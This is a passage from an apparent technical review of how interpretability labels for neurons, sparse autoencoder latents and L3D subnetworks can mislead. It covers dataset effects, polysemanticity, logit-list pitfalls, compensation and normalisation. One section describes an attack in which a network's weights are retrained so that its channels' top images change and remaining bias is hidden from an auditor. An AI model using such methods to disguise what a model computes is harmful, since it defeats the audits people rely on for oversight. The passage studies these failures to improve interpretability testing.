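Some neurons also respond to recognisable features at lower activations. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, but to different types of bird at different activation levels. A label based on the top images would miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals and would be too narrow for neuron 140.

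Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted across its full range of activations. The component in the example above would be labelled roughly "9 × A + 4 × B", which predicts both the rare strong firings and the common weak ones. In a test that replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones its label predicts, their labels scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. However, the concepts have to come from a list chosen in advance, so the method is less open-ended than free-form labelling.

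In language models, too, a neuron's activations can contain information that its label leaves out. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that using GPT-4's labels to choose which GPT-2 XL neurons to edit works about as well on most tasks as choosing neurons at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations correlated best with the target pattern worked much better.

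#### How well people predict activations below the top

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well top images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then judged which of two other images activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks.

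When the two test images also came from the extremes, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy on the units that people predicted best in the easy version did not reliably stay high in the harder ones, so a label that works on extreme images may not work on images that activate the unit slightly less.

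Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. If the top inputs gave the wrong label because the strongest images formed a separate group, like kind A in the example, there would be a second peak near the top. A label can therefore become unreliable just below the top without any visible boundary. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a mixture of kinds, though, because their ranges may overlap.

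Testing all roughly 7,000 units in the classifier GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) makes larger tests more practical by having the language model GPT-5.6 Terra choose between the images instead. The paper uses five pairs of images for each of 1,000 latents.

### The dataset decides which pattern appears

An input list can contain only what is in the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) first clearly showed how much this matters. The researchers studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into vectors. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four text collections, then had people look for a pattern in each set of ten.

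A neuron's top sentences from one collection can suggest a single, simple concept, while its top sentences from another collection suggest a different concept. This happened with neuron 221, the paper's main example. Researchers who used only one of the collections would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

The same thing happened when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the neurons with random directions, meaning random weighted combinations of neurons. The top sentences for a random direction also looked coherent, even though nobody would expect such a direction to represent a concept. A coherent input list is therefore weak evidence that a component is a meaningful part of the model. The top texts for L3D's subnetworks would be stronger evidence if random directions in weight space produced less coherent lists.

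Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the collections of text and to the way BERT arranges its vectors:

- Each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and different collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space.
- Sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they resemble one another.

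The ten northernmost towns in France probably resemble one another in climate and cuisine, and so do the ten northernmost towns in Chile. Someone who saw only the French towns might conclude that "north" means their climate or cuisine.

#### What later work confirmed

van der Ben and colleagues scored labels for sparse autoencoder latents on four collections: the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. They measured how consistent each latent's scores were with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every latent keeps its score from one collection to the next and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. Across two models and four scoring methods, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor.

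Some of these differences may be real, since a latent for legal terms would rarely activate on text from GitHub. Differences in content can't easily explain the results for the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as two collections of general web text. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict.

These results only partly support the warning about datasets. New random draws from the same collection gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.35, which are about as bad, so much of the instability may come from which examples were sampled. The wording of the labels also stayed similar throughout. A label's score on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, but van der Ben and colleagues don't show that the labels themselves changed the way the patterns in BERT did.

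#### Stronger inputs than the dataset contains

The strongest input in a dataset may be far from the strongest possible one. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that generates text to activate a chosen direction. The model wrote eight texts for each of 512 latents. For 31% of the latents, the best of the eight produced a stronger activation than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The best text reached at least half of the ordinary maximum for 78% of the latents, but for 11%, none of the eight activated the latent at all.

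The generated texts are less diverse than ordinary text and may be unlike anything the model processes in use, so they are probably better added to the input list than used to replace it. The "dead" latents that researchers activated are an extreme case of the same problem, because their input lists were empty until someone tried other text.

A simple precaution is to list the top inputs separately for several collections of text, including one similar to the text on which the label will be used. If the lists show different patterns, the label should either cover all of them or name the kind of text it applies to.

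### One label can hide several meanings

Even if the input list includes all of a component's meanings, a single short label may not have room for them. The label writer has to choose one meaning or find a phrase vague enough to cover them all.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, introduced a method that gives each component five labels:

1. Run the model on texts of up to 512 tokens and rank the texts by the component's average activation. Take 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1%.
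2. Convert each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Give a language model the 20 strongest texts from each cluster and ask it for a label.

PRISM's labels for one neuron in the last layers of GPT-2 XL include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods" and "Indefinite articles", which have little in common, even though the neuron had been listed as possibly having a single meaning.

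Kopf and colleagues scored a label by having a language model write ten texts based on it, then comparing the component's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 ordinary texts. The score is *P*, the same share of pairs that FADE uses to calculate clarity, so an unrelated label should score about 0.5 on a neuron.

| Components | One label from an earlier method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
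|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small, latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 wrote the earlier labels for GPT-2 XL, and the other rows use labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote from all of their evidence.

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best-of-five scores, but comparing these with the score of a single label isn't fair, because PRISM produces five labels and only the highest score counts. With ten texts per label, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five unrelated labels would average about 0.61. The scores of 0.85 and 0.71 for neurons are well above that, so at least one of the five labels usually describes something that activates the neuron.

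The average score matters more for the claim that a neuron has several meanings. If all five labels named real triggers, they should all score well, but the average for GPT-2 XL is only 0.65, about the same as for a single label. Some of PRISM's labels must be much weaker than the best one, and they may describe clusters in the texts that have little to do with the neuron.

PRISM does no better on latents than a single label. This may be partly because it ranks texts by average activation, and a latent that fires strongly on one token in 512 has a very low average. The scoring formula also gives no credit for ties, and a latent that stays at zero on both texts produces a tie. This may be why Gemma's average score is below 0.5.

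PRISM also fixes the number of labels at five. A component with one meaning gets five versions of the same label, and at least three meanings go unlabelled in a component with eight. Kopf and colleagues tried other numbers and found that more clusters improved the best label but lowered the average, because coherent patterns were split. PRISM can also miss meanings that appear only at lower activations, since it uses only the top 1% of texts.

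PRISM measures how similar a component's five labels are to one another to detect how many meanings the component has. In a small study, seven people rated the similarity of the labels for eight components, and their ratings largely agreed with PRISM's. For one GPT-2 XL neuron with several meanings, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38, where 1 would mean that all five labels describe the same thing.

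Another response is to look for components that need only one label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 random neurons with 50 random sparse autoencoder latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts, while the latents were much easier to interpret. The latents were also more specific in an automated test on random samples. Kopf and colleagues found that the five labels for a Gemma latent were more alike than those for other components. But using latents only reduces the problem of multiple meanings, and a latent with one meaning can still have the wrong label.

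### The inputs can share a property that isn't the cause

Any set of texts has many things in common, and the label writer has to guess which one the component responds to. He and colleagues describe a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to match that label didn't activate the latent at all, because the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label probably named a property that the top texts did share.

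Photographs make this problem worse because many things appear together in them. You can't tell from a list of dog photographs whether a neuron responds to the whole face or only to the eyes, since nearly every photograph with one also has the other.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could tell which part of an image mattered to a unit's activation. They took an image that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

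Participants who saw nine of the unit's top images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy with the main object more visible would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored 73% with the top images and 62% without. Participants who saw synthetic images, which some researchers had expected to isolate the cause better, also scored 67%.

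Top images helped people only a little in finding what made a unit activate. The patches had a fixed size and shape, which made the task harder when the important part was small or irregular. Even so, the results suggest that someone can recognise the kind of image that activates a unit without knowing what in the image activates it.

#### Changing only the supposed cause

A direct remedy is to change only the property named in the label. *LINE* (2026) does this with a generative model that removes the labelled object from a photograph. Removing a volcano from one image and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the neurons with those labels almost to zero.

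If removing a steam train from an image lowers a neuron's activation, that is much better evidence that the neuron responds to steam trains than a list of images that contain them. But removing the train probably removes its smoke and tracks as well, so a neuron that responds to smoke would pass the same test. Researchers could check this by removing only the smoke, or by adding smoke to a picture without a train.

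The equivalent for text is to replace one word at a time. Changing "Hates" to "Loves" should stop a latent for the word "Hates" from firing, but a latent for third-person singular verbs should keep firing.

#### Causes that the reader can't see

The cause of an activation may not appear in the examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses up to 12 examples for each latent, with no more than 18 tokens on either side of the token where the activation peaks. In a model that predicts the next token, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the tokens after the peak can't have caused it. Each example therefore shows at most 19 tokens that could have caused it, the peak token and the 18 before it, although the original text may have contained hundreds more.

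Suppose a latent fires on people's names, but only in legal contracts. If the contract's title is 200 tokens earlier, the examples may look like ordinary sentences with names in them, and "people's names" would seem a good label. But that label would wrongly predict that the latent fires on names in novels, and a reader couldn't tell why from the examples.

L3D mostly avoids this problem because its samples are only 16 tokens long. The model reads nothing outside the sample, so the cause must be somewhere in it. But if a subnetwork's main role depends on a longer context, its input list will never show that role.

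Position and length are also easy to overlook, because people and language models both tend to read examples for their meaning. Some of the patterns that annotators found in BERT were about sentence length rather than meaning, and the labels for two VPD subcomponents did not mention that the subcomponents tend to activate near the start of a text. It would help to give the label writer each token's position and each text's length, and to check whether the component still fires when the same words are moved to another position.

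### Changing the top inputs on purpose

All of these failures can happen by accident, but someone who controls a network's weights can also make its input lists misleading deliberately. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) did this to the channels of image classifiers. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image. They trained the classifiers further to reduce each channel's activation on its ten top images while keeping the network's predictions close to the original ones.

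They applied this attack to every channel in a late layer of the classifier AlexNet. In the examples they display, each channel's top five images were all replaced, usually by images of something else. The network's accuracy was 56.2% after the attack, compared with 56.5% after extra training without it. They also trained the same layer to respond to photographs of goldfish. One channel's top images were mostly peacocks before this attack and mostly goldfish afterward.

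The attack barely changed the network's predictions, but it did change the channels. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a large set of images by each channel's activation before and after the attack and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.53 when they pushed down the original top images, meaning that about three quarters of all pairs of images kept their order. After ordinary extra training, it was 0.97, or about 98% of pairs, so a change as large as the attack's seems unlikely unless someone trains for it.

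The new top images do activate the channel most, so the input list is accurate in that sense. It is misleading because much of the channel's old behaviour remains at lower activations, like kind B in the example with 100,000 firings. Nanfack and colleagues also checked whether the old roles had moved to other channels, and found little sign of this.

The attack hardly changed synthetic images, which researchers create by adjusting pixels to activate a channel as much as possible. For one channel, the synthetic image still suggested cats even though most of the top photographs were of goldfish. Comparing synthetic and real images could reveal this attack. However, an attacker might be able to alter both at once, which Nanfack and colleagues didn't try.

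The attack could also hide bias. In another experiment, Nanfack and colleagues chose neurons whose labels concerned people and trained the network to make those neurons' top images more balanced between the genders. The network remained almost as biased as before, and the gap between the genders in how often it recognised baseball players fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the top images could have concluded that the network had become much fairer.

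The attack requires access to the weights and deliberate extra training, so researchers who trained a network themselves can usually ignore this risk, but it matters to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide.

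## Why can the most affected logits give the wrong label?

The label can be wrong even when every derivative in the logit list is correct. Each derivative measures how fast a token's logit changes, but readers want to know how the component changes the prediction, which can be very different.

### A large shift can barely change the prediction

Let z_i be the logit of token *i* and p_i its probability. The softmax function gives

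ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ e^(z_j).

Suppose a small step along a component changes each logit at the rate g_i. The left side then changes at the rate dp_i / p_i, and the right side at the rate g_i − Σ p_j g_j, so

dp_i = p_i (g_i − Σ p_j g_j).

The sum is the average logit shift, weighted by each token's probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit shifts upward by more than this average, and its probability can barely increase if it starts near zero.

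For example, suppose a text ends in "shook his" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit shift per unit | Probability change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 6 | 0.976 | 0.4 | +0.0043 |
| neck | 2 | 0.018 | 0.3 | −0.0017 |
| other | 1 | 0.007 | 0 | −0.0026 |
| Warning | −8 | 0.0000008 | 0.9 | +0.0000004 |

"Warning" comes first in the logit list, but its probability hardly changes. Even if the logits kept shifting at the same rates, it would take a step of 28 units for the logit of "Warning" to equal that of "head". "Neck" becomes less likely although its logit rises, because it rises by only 0.3 and the average shift is about 0.396. The probability of "Other" falls even more, because its logit doesn't change.

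The order of the logit list is also partly arbitrary. If we subtract 0.5 from all four shifts, they become −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. The average also falls by 0.5, so the effect on every probability stays the same. But a ranking by absolute size now starts with "other" and puts "head" last. Two components can therefore have the same effect on the model's predictions but very different logit lists.

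L3D's ranking of texts gives very unlikely tokens almost no weight, but its ranking of tokens ignores probability. This may be why subnetwork 18's list for "shook his" has "izing" and "Warning" right after "head".

Chrisman and colleagues did not test this inference. It explains how a stray token can stay on the list, but not why its logit moves so far. Perhaps training hardly corrects the logits of tokens that are already very unlikely, so those logits can move in meaningless ways. One could check by ranking the tokens again by the change in their probability and seeing whether the fragments disappear.

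Ranking by probability can also miss a token that the component keeps very unlikely, because a small change to the component will barely change that token's probability. It would be safer to print both the logit ranking and the probability ranking.

### Promoting and suppressing a token can look the same

Because L3D's logit lists omit signs, "head" would top the list whether the subnetwork made it more likely or less likely. A reader would probably label the subnetwork "predicts 'head'" in both cases.

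The missing signs can also hide how the tokens on a list are related. For example, the label "predicts a character's name" seems to fit the tokens that subnetwork 3 most affects on one text, but not on another. On a text that ends "there was a boy named", those tokens are "Tim", "Jack", "James", "Lily" and "Alex". On a text that ends "They pretended to be kings and", they are "queens", "she", "princes", "her" and "She".

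This subnetwork may shift the balance between male and female words, so that the logit for "Lily" falls when those for "Tim" and "Jack" rise. Or the logits for all the names may rise and fall together. "Distinguishes boys from girls" would be a good label only in the first case. The signs of the derivatives would show which case is true, but the table omits them.

The signs of the effects on the logits would not show whether the trained model promotes or suppresses boys' names, because L3D is equally likely to learn a direction or its opposite. In the toy model of superposition, Chrisman and colleagues could see that one subnetwork pointed the opposite way from the original weights because they knew what those weights did. For a language model, researchers could choose whichever sign agrees better with the trained weights. This would make the lists consistent, but only by convention, since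 L3D does not split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights.

Neurons and latents have an activation, so their signs are easier to interpret. Along the direct route to the output, a neuron changes each logit by its activation multiplied by a fixed number for that token. If the activation is negative, the neuron makes the tokens it appears to promote less likely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched four language models for components involved in judging whether a statement is true. They selected a component if a word for truth or falsity, in any language, was among the tokens it promoted most or the tokens it suppressed most. They would have missed some of these components if they had checked only the promoted tokens.

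### A small step may not predict a large one

The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to the component, but most labels suggest something about the effect of a large one. For example, "completes 'Thank' with 'you'" suggests that the model would do worse at this without the component. Later parts of the network can make the effect of removing or amplifying a component very different from the effect of a tiny change.

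The table shows three simple ways a token can have a derivative of zero, and so be missing from the logit list, even though the component matters for that token. The step size is *s*.

| Problem | Change in the logit | Derivative at *s* = 0 | Effect of a larger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | min(3 + *s*, 1) − 1 | 0 | −1 at *s* = −3 |
| Threshold | max(*s* − 1, 0) | 0 | +2 at *s* = 3 |
| Cancellation | *s* − min(*s*, 0.5) | 0 | +2.5 at *s* = 3 |

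In the saturation example, the component contributes 3 to a later unit whose output cannot exceed 1. Small changes to that contribution don't affect the output, but removing the component reduces it to 0. In the threshold example, a later unit stays off until the component's contribution has risen by 1. In the cancellation example, the component raises the logit by one route and lowers it equally by a second, until the second route reaches its limit of 0.5.

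The derivative can also overestimate the effect. If the derivative is 3 but the logit stops rising after an increase of 0.3, a full step raises the logit by a tenth of what the derivative predicts.

#### How well do derivatives work in practice?

Chrisman and colleagues argue that derivatives work surprisingly well in today's networks. They cite attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. They also cite steering vectors, which researchers compute from the difference between two sets of activations and which still work when scaled up beyond that difference. They say this is because large networks probably have more weights than they need, so the model's behaviour changes smoothly over a wide region around the trained weights.

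They list the reliance on derivatives among L3D's fundamental challenges and say that some directions may be too irregular for the method. They hope that comparing each output with random references will average out some of the irregularity. They also note that a future training method might produce networks that behave less smoothly.

Two of the L3D researchers, Bushnaq and Sharkey, were more critical of gradient-based estimates in a later paper with Braun, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They write that these estimates are often poor approximations of a component's true causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. They were mainly criticizing their own earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which used gradients to decide which components to train on each input. If the gradients picked the wrong components, training would teach those components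 to perform the computation, and the mistake would become part of the decomposition.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) instead tests ablations directly, by weakening components by random amounts in many combinations and checking whether the output changes. It found the expected components in two toy models where APD had failed. But Bushnaq and colleagues changed several things at once. For instance, APD required the number of active components to be specified in advance, and SPD does not. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much the use of gradients had harmed APD's results.

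The criticism matters more for how L3D finds its subnetworks than for how it prints their logits, because an error during training can change all the subnetworks, while an error in a printed derivative affects only one entry in a list. Neither paper compares L3D's logit lists with the effects of larger steps in a language model.

#### A measurement in a larger model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. They added random noise to the weights of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct while it worked on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They also used derivatives to predict the logits of each noisy model.

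Both calculations used the same fixed texts, so an early difference could not affect everything after it. Dufour and colleagues then took the positions where the noise changed the model's most likely token and counted how often the derivatives predicted the same new token.

| Standard deviation of the noise in each weight | Changes that the derivatives reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
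| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

Most of their other experiments used noise of about 0.001. At that level, derivatives taken through every layer of a fairly large model were right about nine times in ten. This is encouraging for L3D's logit lists, which use the same kind of derivative. But when the noise was six times larger, the derivatives were right only one time in four.

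The step sizes in the table don't apply to L3D. With seven billion weights, noise of 0.001 in each moves the model a total distance of about 84 in weight space (0.001 × √7,000,000,000), while L3D's directions have a length of 1. Random noise is also spread over the whole network, whereas an L3D direction changes only one block and is chosen because it strongly affects some outputs. A step along it may therefore push particular neurons past a threshold at a much shorter distance than random noise would.

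The test also covers only the most likely token. Many of the changes probably happened where two tokens were nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to swap them. The test doesn't check whether the derivatives were right for very unlikely tokens such as "Warning", or count cases in which the derivatives predicted a change that never happened.

Removing a component can be a large change, so a list of its most affected logits is better evidence that strengthening the component slightly raises the logit for "you" than that the component is necessary for the model to output "you".

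### Components that act through other parts

A component near the output can add directly to a token's logit. Most components are further back, and their effect on the logits depends on how later layers process their output. Unlike vocabulary projection, a logit's derivative computed on a real text takes those layers into account, but a reader can still misinterpret it.

Attention is the clearest example. An attention layer compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the match determines how much information the layer takes from each one. The value matrix determines what that information is. A component in the query or key matrix therefore changes which positions the layer takes information from.

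Suppose a component in an attention layer makes the layer attend to the most recently mentioned character. The most affected logit would be "Lily" in a story about Lily and "Tom" in a story about Tom. The label "predicts names" would be close, but it would miss that the component finds a character earlier in the text. A reader could work this out only by comparing each list of affected logits with its text. Averaging the derivatives over many stories would make this harder, since each name would appear in only a few of them. L3D's subnetworks can change the query, key, value and output matrices together, so one logit list may combine the effects of changing where the layer attends and what it reads there.

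The softmax function in the attention layer causes a further problem. If a position receives a share *w* of the attention, a small increase in its score raises that share at the rate

w (1 − w).

This rate is 0.25 when the position receives half the attention, but only about 0.01 when it receives 99%. A query component could be the whole reason that the layer attends to "Lily" and still have a tiny derivative, because the attention is already close to its maximum.

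Dufour and colleagues found indirect evidence that changes to queries and keys have weaker effects. In their main experiment, they made many noisy copies of a model, kept the copies that did best on 200 practice examples, and had those copies vote on each answer. Adding noise to all the weights raised accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to only the query or key matrix of the first block gave 85–89% of that gain, compared with 96–103% for the other parts of the block.

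The difference was larger in the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, tested on school mathematics problems. Noise in the value matrix raised accuracy by 7.6 points, while noise in the query or key matrix raised it by only 1.4. Dufour and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention softmax. But these figures measure the accuracy of a group of models, so they don't show how much a typical query component's logit list understates its importance.

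### When later layers push back

Later layers can partly undo a component's effect on the token that would best describe it. Suppose a component raises the logits of "True" and "Yes" at rates of 1 and 0.3, and later components respond by lowering "True" at a rate of 0.8. The overall rates are then 0.2 for "True" and 0.3 for "Yes". A derivative that follows the full path measures this overall effect, so it ranks "Yes" first. Vocabulary projection ranks "True" first because it measures only what the component itself writes.

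Compensation by other components can greatly reduce the measured effect of removing a component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a model that has to choose between two names and gives the correct one a logit 2.57 higher than the other. Removing three attention heads that normally supply the correct name changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Someone who judged the three heads by removing them would conclude that they had little to do with names.

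Whether a derivative can detect such compensation depends on how the backups work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats them as dormant, doing little until the main heads are removed. In that case, a small change would not activate them, and the derivative would miss their effect. But if the later components always respond in proportion to the change, the derivative includes their response.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is proportional. Removing a component tests only one size of change, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that was responding all along. They varied the size instead:

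1. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted.
2. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the difference in logits between the right verdict and the wrong one.
3. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal activation (+1) through the midpoint between the pair's two activations (0) to their activation on the opposite statement (−1), and then beyond.
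4. At each step, they measured how much other components helped or hurt the verdict.

If *E* is the contribution of a later component and λ is the setting of the main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

fitted well between +1 and −1. Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. A negative γ means that the component pushes against them. Of 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

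The straight lines also predicted settings that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, with a typical error of 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so a derivative would be a good guide only within the range of normal activations.

Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their promoted or suppressed tokens included words such as "true" and "false". A label based on those tokens would suggest that all the components help with the verdict, but many had no effect on it and others opposed it. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 when the main neurons were normal, but raised it by 3.9 once Ahmad and colleagues had pushed the main neurons far enough the other way. The label "concerns truth and falsity" fits that neuron in both cases, so a reader could not learn from it that the neuron's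 effect reverses.

The evidence for proportional compensation comes mainly from true-or-false questions. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a circuit in the small model GPT-2 for choosing between names, and seven of the ten heads they could affect followed the same rule. The other three did not, so some backups may still be dormant. The share of components that push back is specific to this study, because the researchers looked only at components with recognisable tokens.

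Compensation also makes it less clear what it means for a model to need a component. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a component can help produce an output even if the network would compensate for its removal. A label should make clear whether it describes what the component contributes or what would happen without it.

### Components that change the model's confidence

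Some components affect the prediction without favouring any particular token. They work through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant size just before the unembedding matrix.

Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, (6, 8), and normalisation divides them by the vector's length, which is 10. The result is (0.6, 0.8). Now remove the component that supplied the 8. The vector becomes (6, 0), its length is 6, and the result is (1, 0). A logit equal to the first normalised number rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the component added nothing to the first number in the residual stream.

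Researchers often ignore this. Direct logit attribution, a version of vocabulary projection for a particular text, keeps the divisor from the normal run, so it estimates no effect on that logit. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared the estimate for the correct next token with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting each head's output just before the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 66%.

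*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the last feed-forward layer that have large weights but very little direct effect on the logits. Training normally penalises large weights, so these probably have a use. The neurons appear to rely on normalisation. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, which makes the residual stream longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else, including the differences between logits.

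If normalisation halves the logits 4, 2 and 0, the order of the tokens stays the same, but the top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Vocabulary projection would show almost nothing for a neuron that caused this, and a label writer might describe whatever noise was left.

A derivative that follows the full path includes the effect of normalisation, but its list of logits can still be misleading. The four tokens after "shook his" again have logits 6, 2, 1 and −8. If a component shrinks all the logits in proportion, they change at rates of −6, −2, −1 and +8, so "Warning" again comes first in the list and "head" second. The probability of "head" falls by about 0.10 per unit, and nearly all of that goes to "neck" and "other". The right label is "makes the model less certain", but the list looks like one set phrase and some noise.

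Some of the fragments in L3D's tables could come from components like this, but Chrisman and colleagues don't report how the subnetworks affect confidence. Averaging effects over texts would help identify such components. The likely tokens differ from text to text, so a confidence component shouldn't consistently affect the same tokens most. Its effect on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, should be more consistent.

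Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation by replacing its changing divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and training the model a little further after each replacement. The confidence neurons then had no effect, and direct logit attribution became exact. On text similar to their training data, the models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model.

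Researchers could therefore compute cleaner logit lists in a model without normalisation. Removing normalisation requires extra training, which changes the model, so a label from the altered version may not fit the original. Baroni and colleagues tried this only on the GPT-2 family, and the largest altered model did extremely badly on a few unusual texts.

Normalisation also can't explain all the errors in first-order estimates. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate without it, although researchers had expected it to. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The remaining errors presumably come from the attention and feed-forward layers.

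### Roles that no token can name

Each entry in a logit list is a single token, so the list works best for a component that predicts a specific word, but some components have roles that don't correspond to any particular word.

L3D's subnetwork 15 is an example. Its top texts end partway through words, and its logit lists contain possible endings:

| End of the text | Most affected logits |
|---|---|
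| Ducky tri | ump, pping, onto, over, inged |
| Tim and Sue laughed and cl | apping, ap, aps, amb, ink |
| As they j | ogging, olly, ogg, umbled, ogs |
| They both pulled and tug | on, ging, full stop, and, ed |

The fragments make sense once they are joined to the texts, as in "clapping" and "jogging". "Finishes a word that the model has already started" would be a reasonable label, but a reader couldn't guess it from "ump", "apping" and "ogging" alone. Even this label doesn't cover the whole entry, because the fifth text ends with "named Max", and "Max" is already a complete word. Averaging over texts would make the list harder to interpret, because it would separate each ending from the beginning that explains it.

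These fragments also show that a strange-looking token isn't always noise. "Ogging" is as odd in isolation as "izing" or "ptions", but the model needs it to write "jogging". A reader who ignored all fragments would miss what the subnetwork does.

L3D's list of affected logits covers only the next token, so it can also miss a component's effects on later tokens. If a component becomes active at "New" and helps the model write "New York City", the list would show "York" but not "City". A component that prepares a rhyme or keeps track of an opening bracket might hardly affect the next token at all. A derivative that includes later positions, such as the averaged Jacobian, can capture these delayed effects, but because it averages over positions, it doesn't show when each token would appear.

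Components that respond to position are also hard to name. If a component marks the start of a text, its effect on the logits depends on what the text is about. The most affected tokens might be "upon" in a story and "import" in a computer program, which have only their position in common.

Some structural roles do have a token of their own. For all five of subnetwork 2's top texts, the most affected logit is the special marker that ends a text. The next most affected are words and punctuation that could begin another sentence. A reader could reasonably conclude that the subnetwork affects whether the story stops. For roles without a token of their own, such as positional or multi-token roles, there seem to be no measurements of how often they lead to a wrong label.

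## How can a label be tested before anyone relies on it?

A label describes both the inputs that drive a component and the outputs it affects. Each description can be wrong in several ways, so no single score can establish whether the label is right. It is more reliable to run a series of tests on one component's label, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

### Compare it with a network that has learned nothing

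An input list can be readable for reasons that have nothing to do with training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family of language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

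- the trained model
- a copy with random numbers for weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The noise version is a control, so labels should fail on it. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 random latents, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly with fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scoring model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

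In the largest of these models, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

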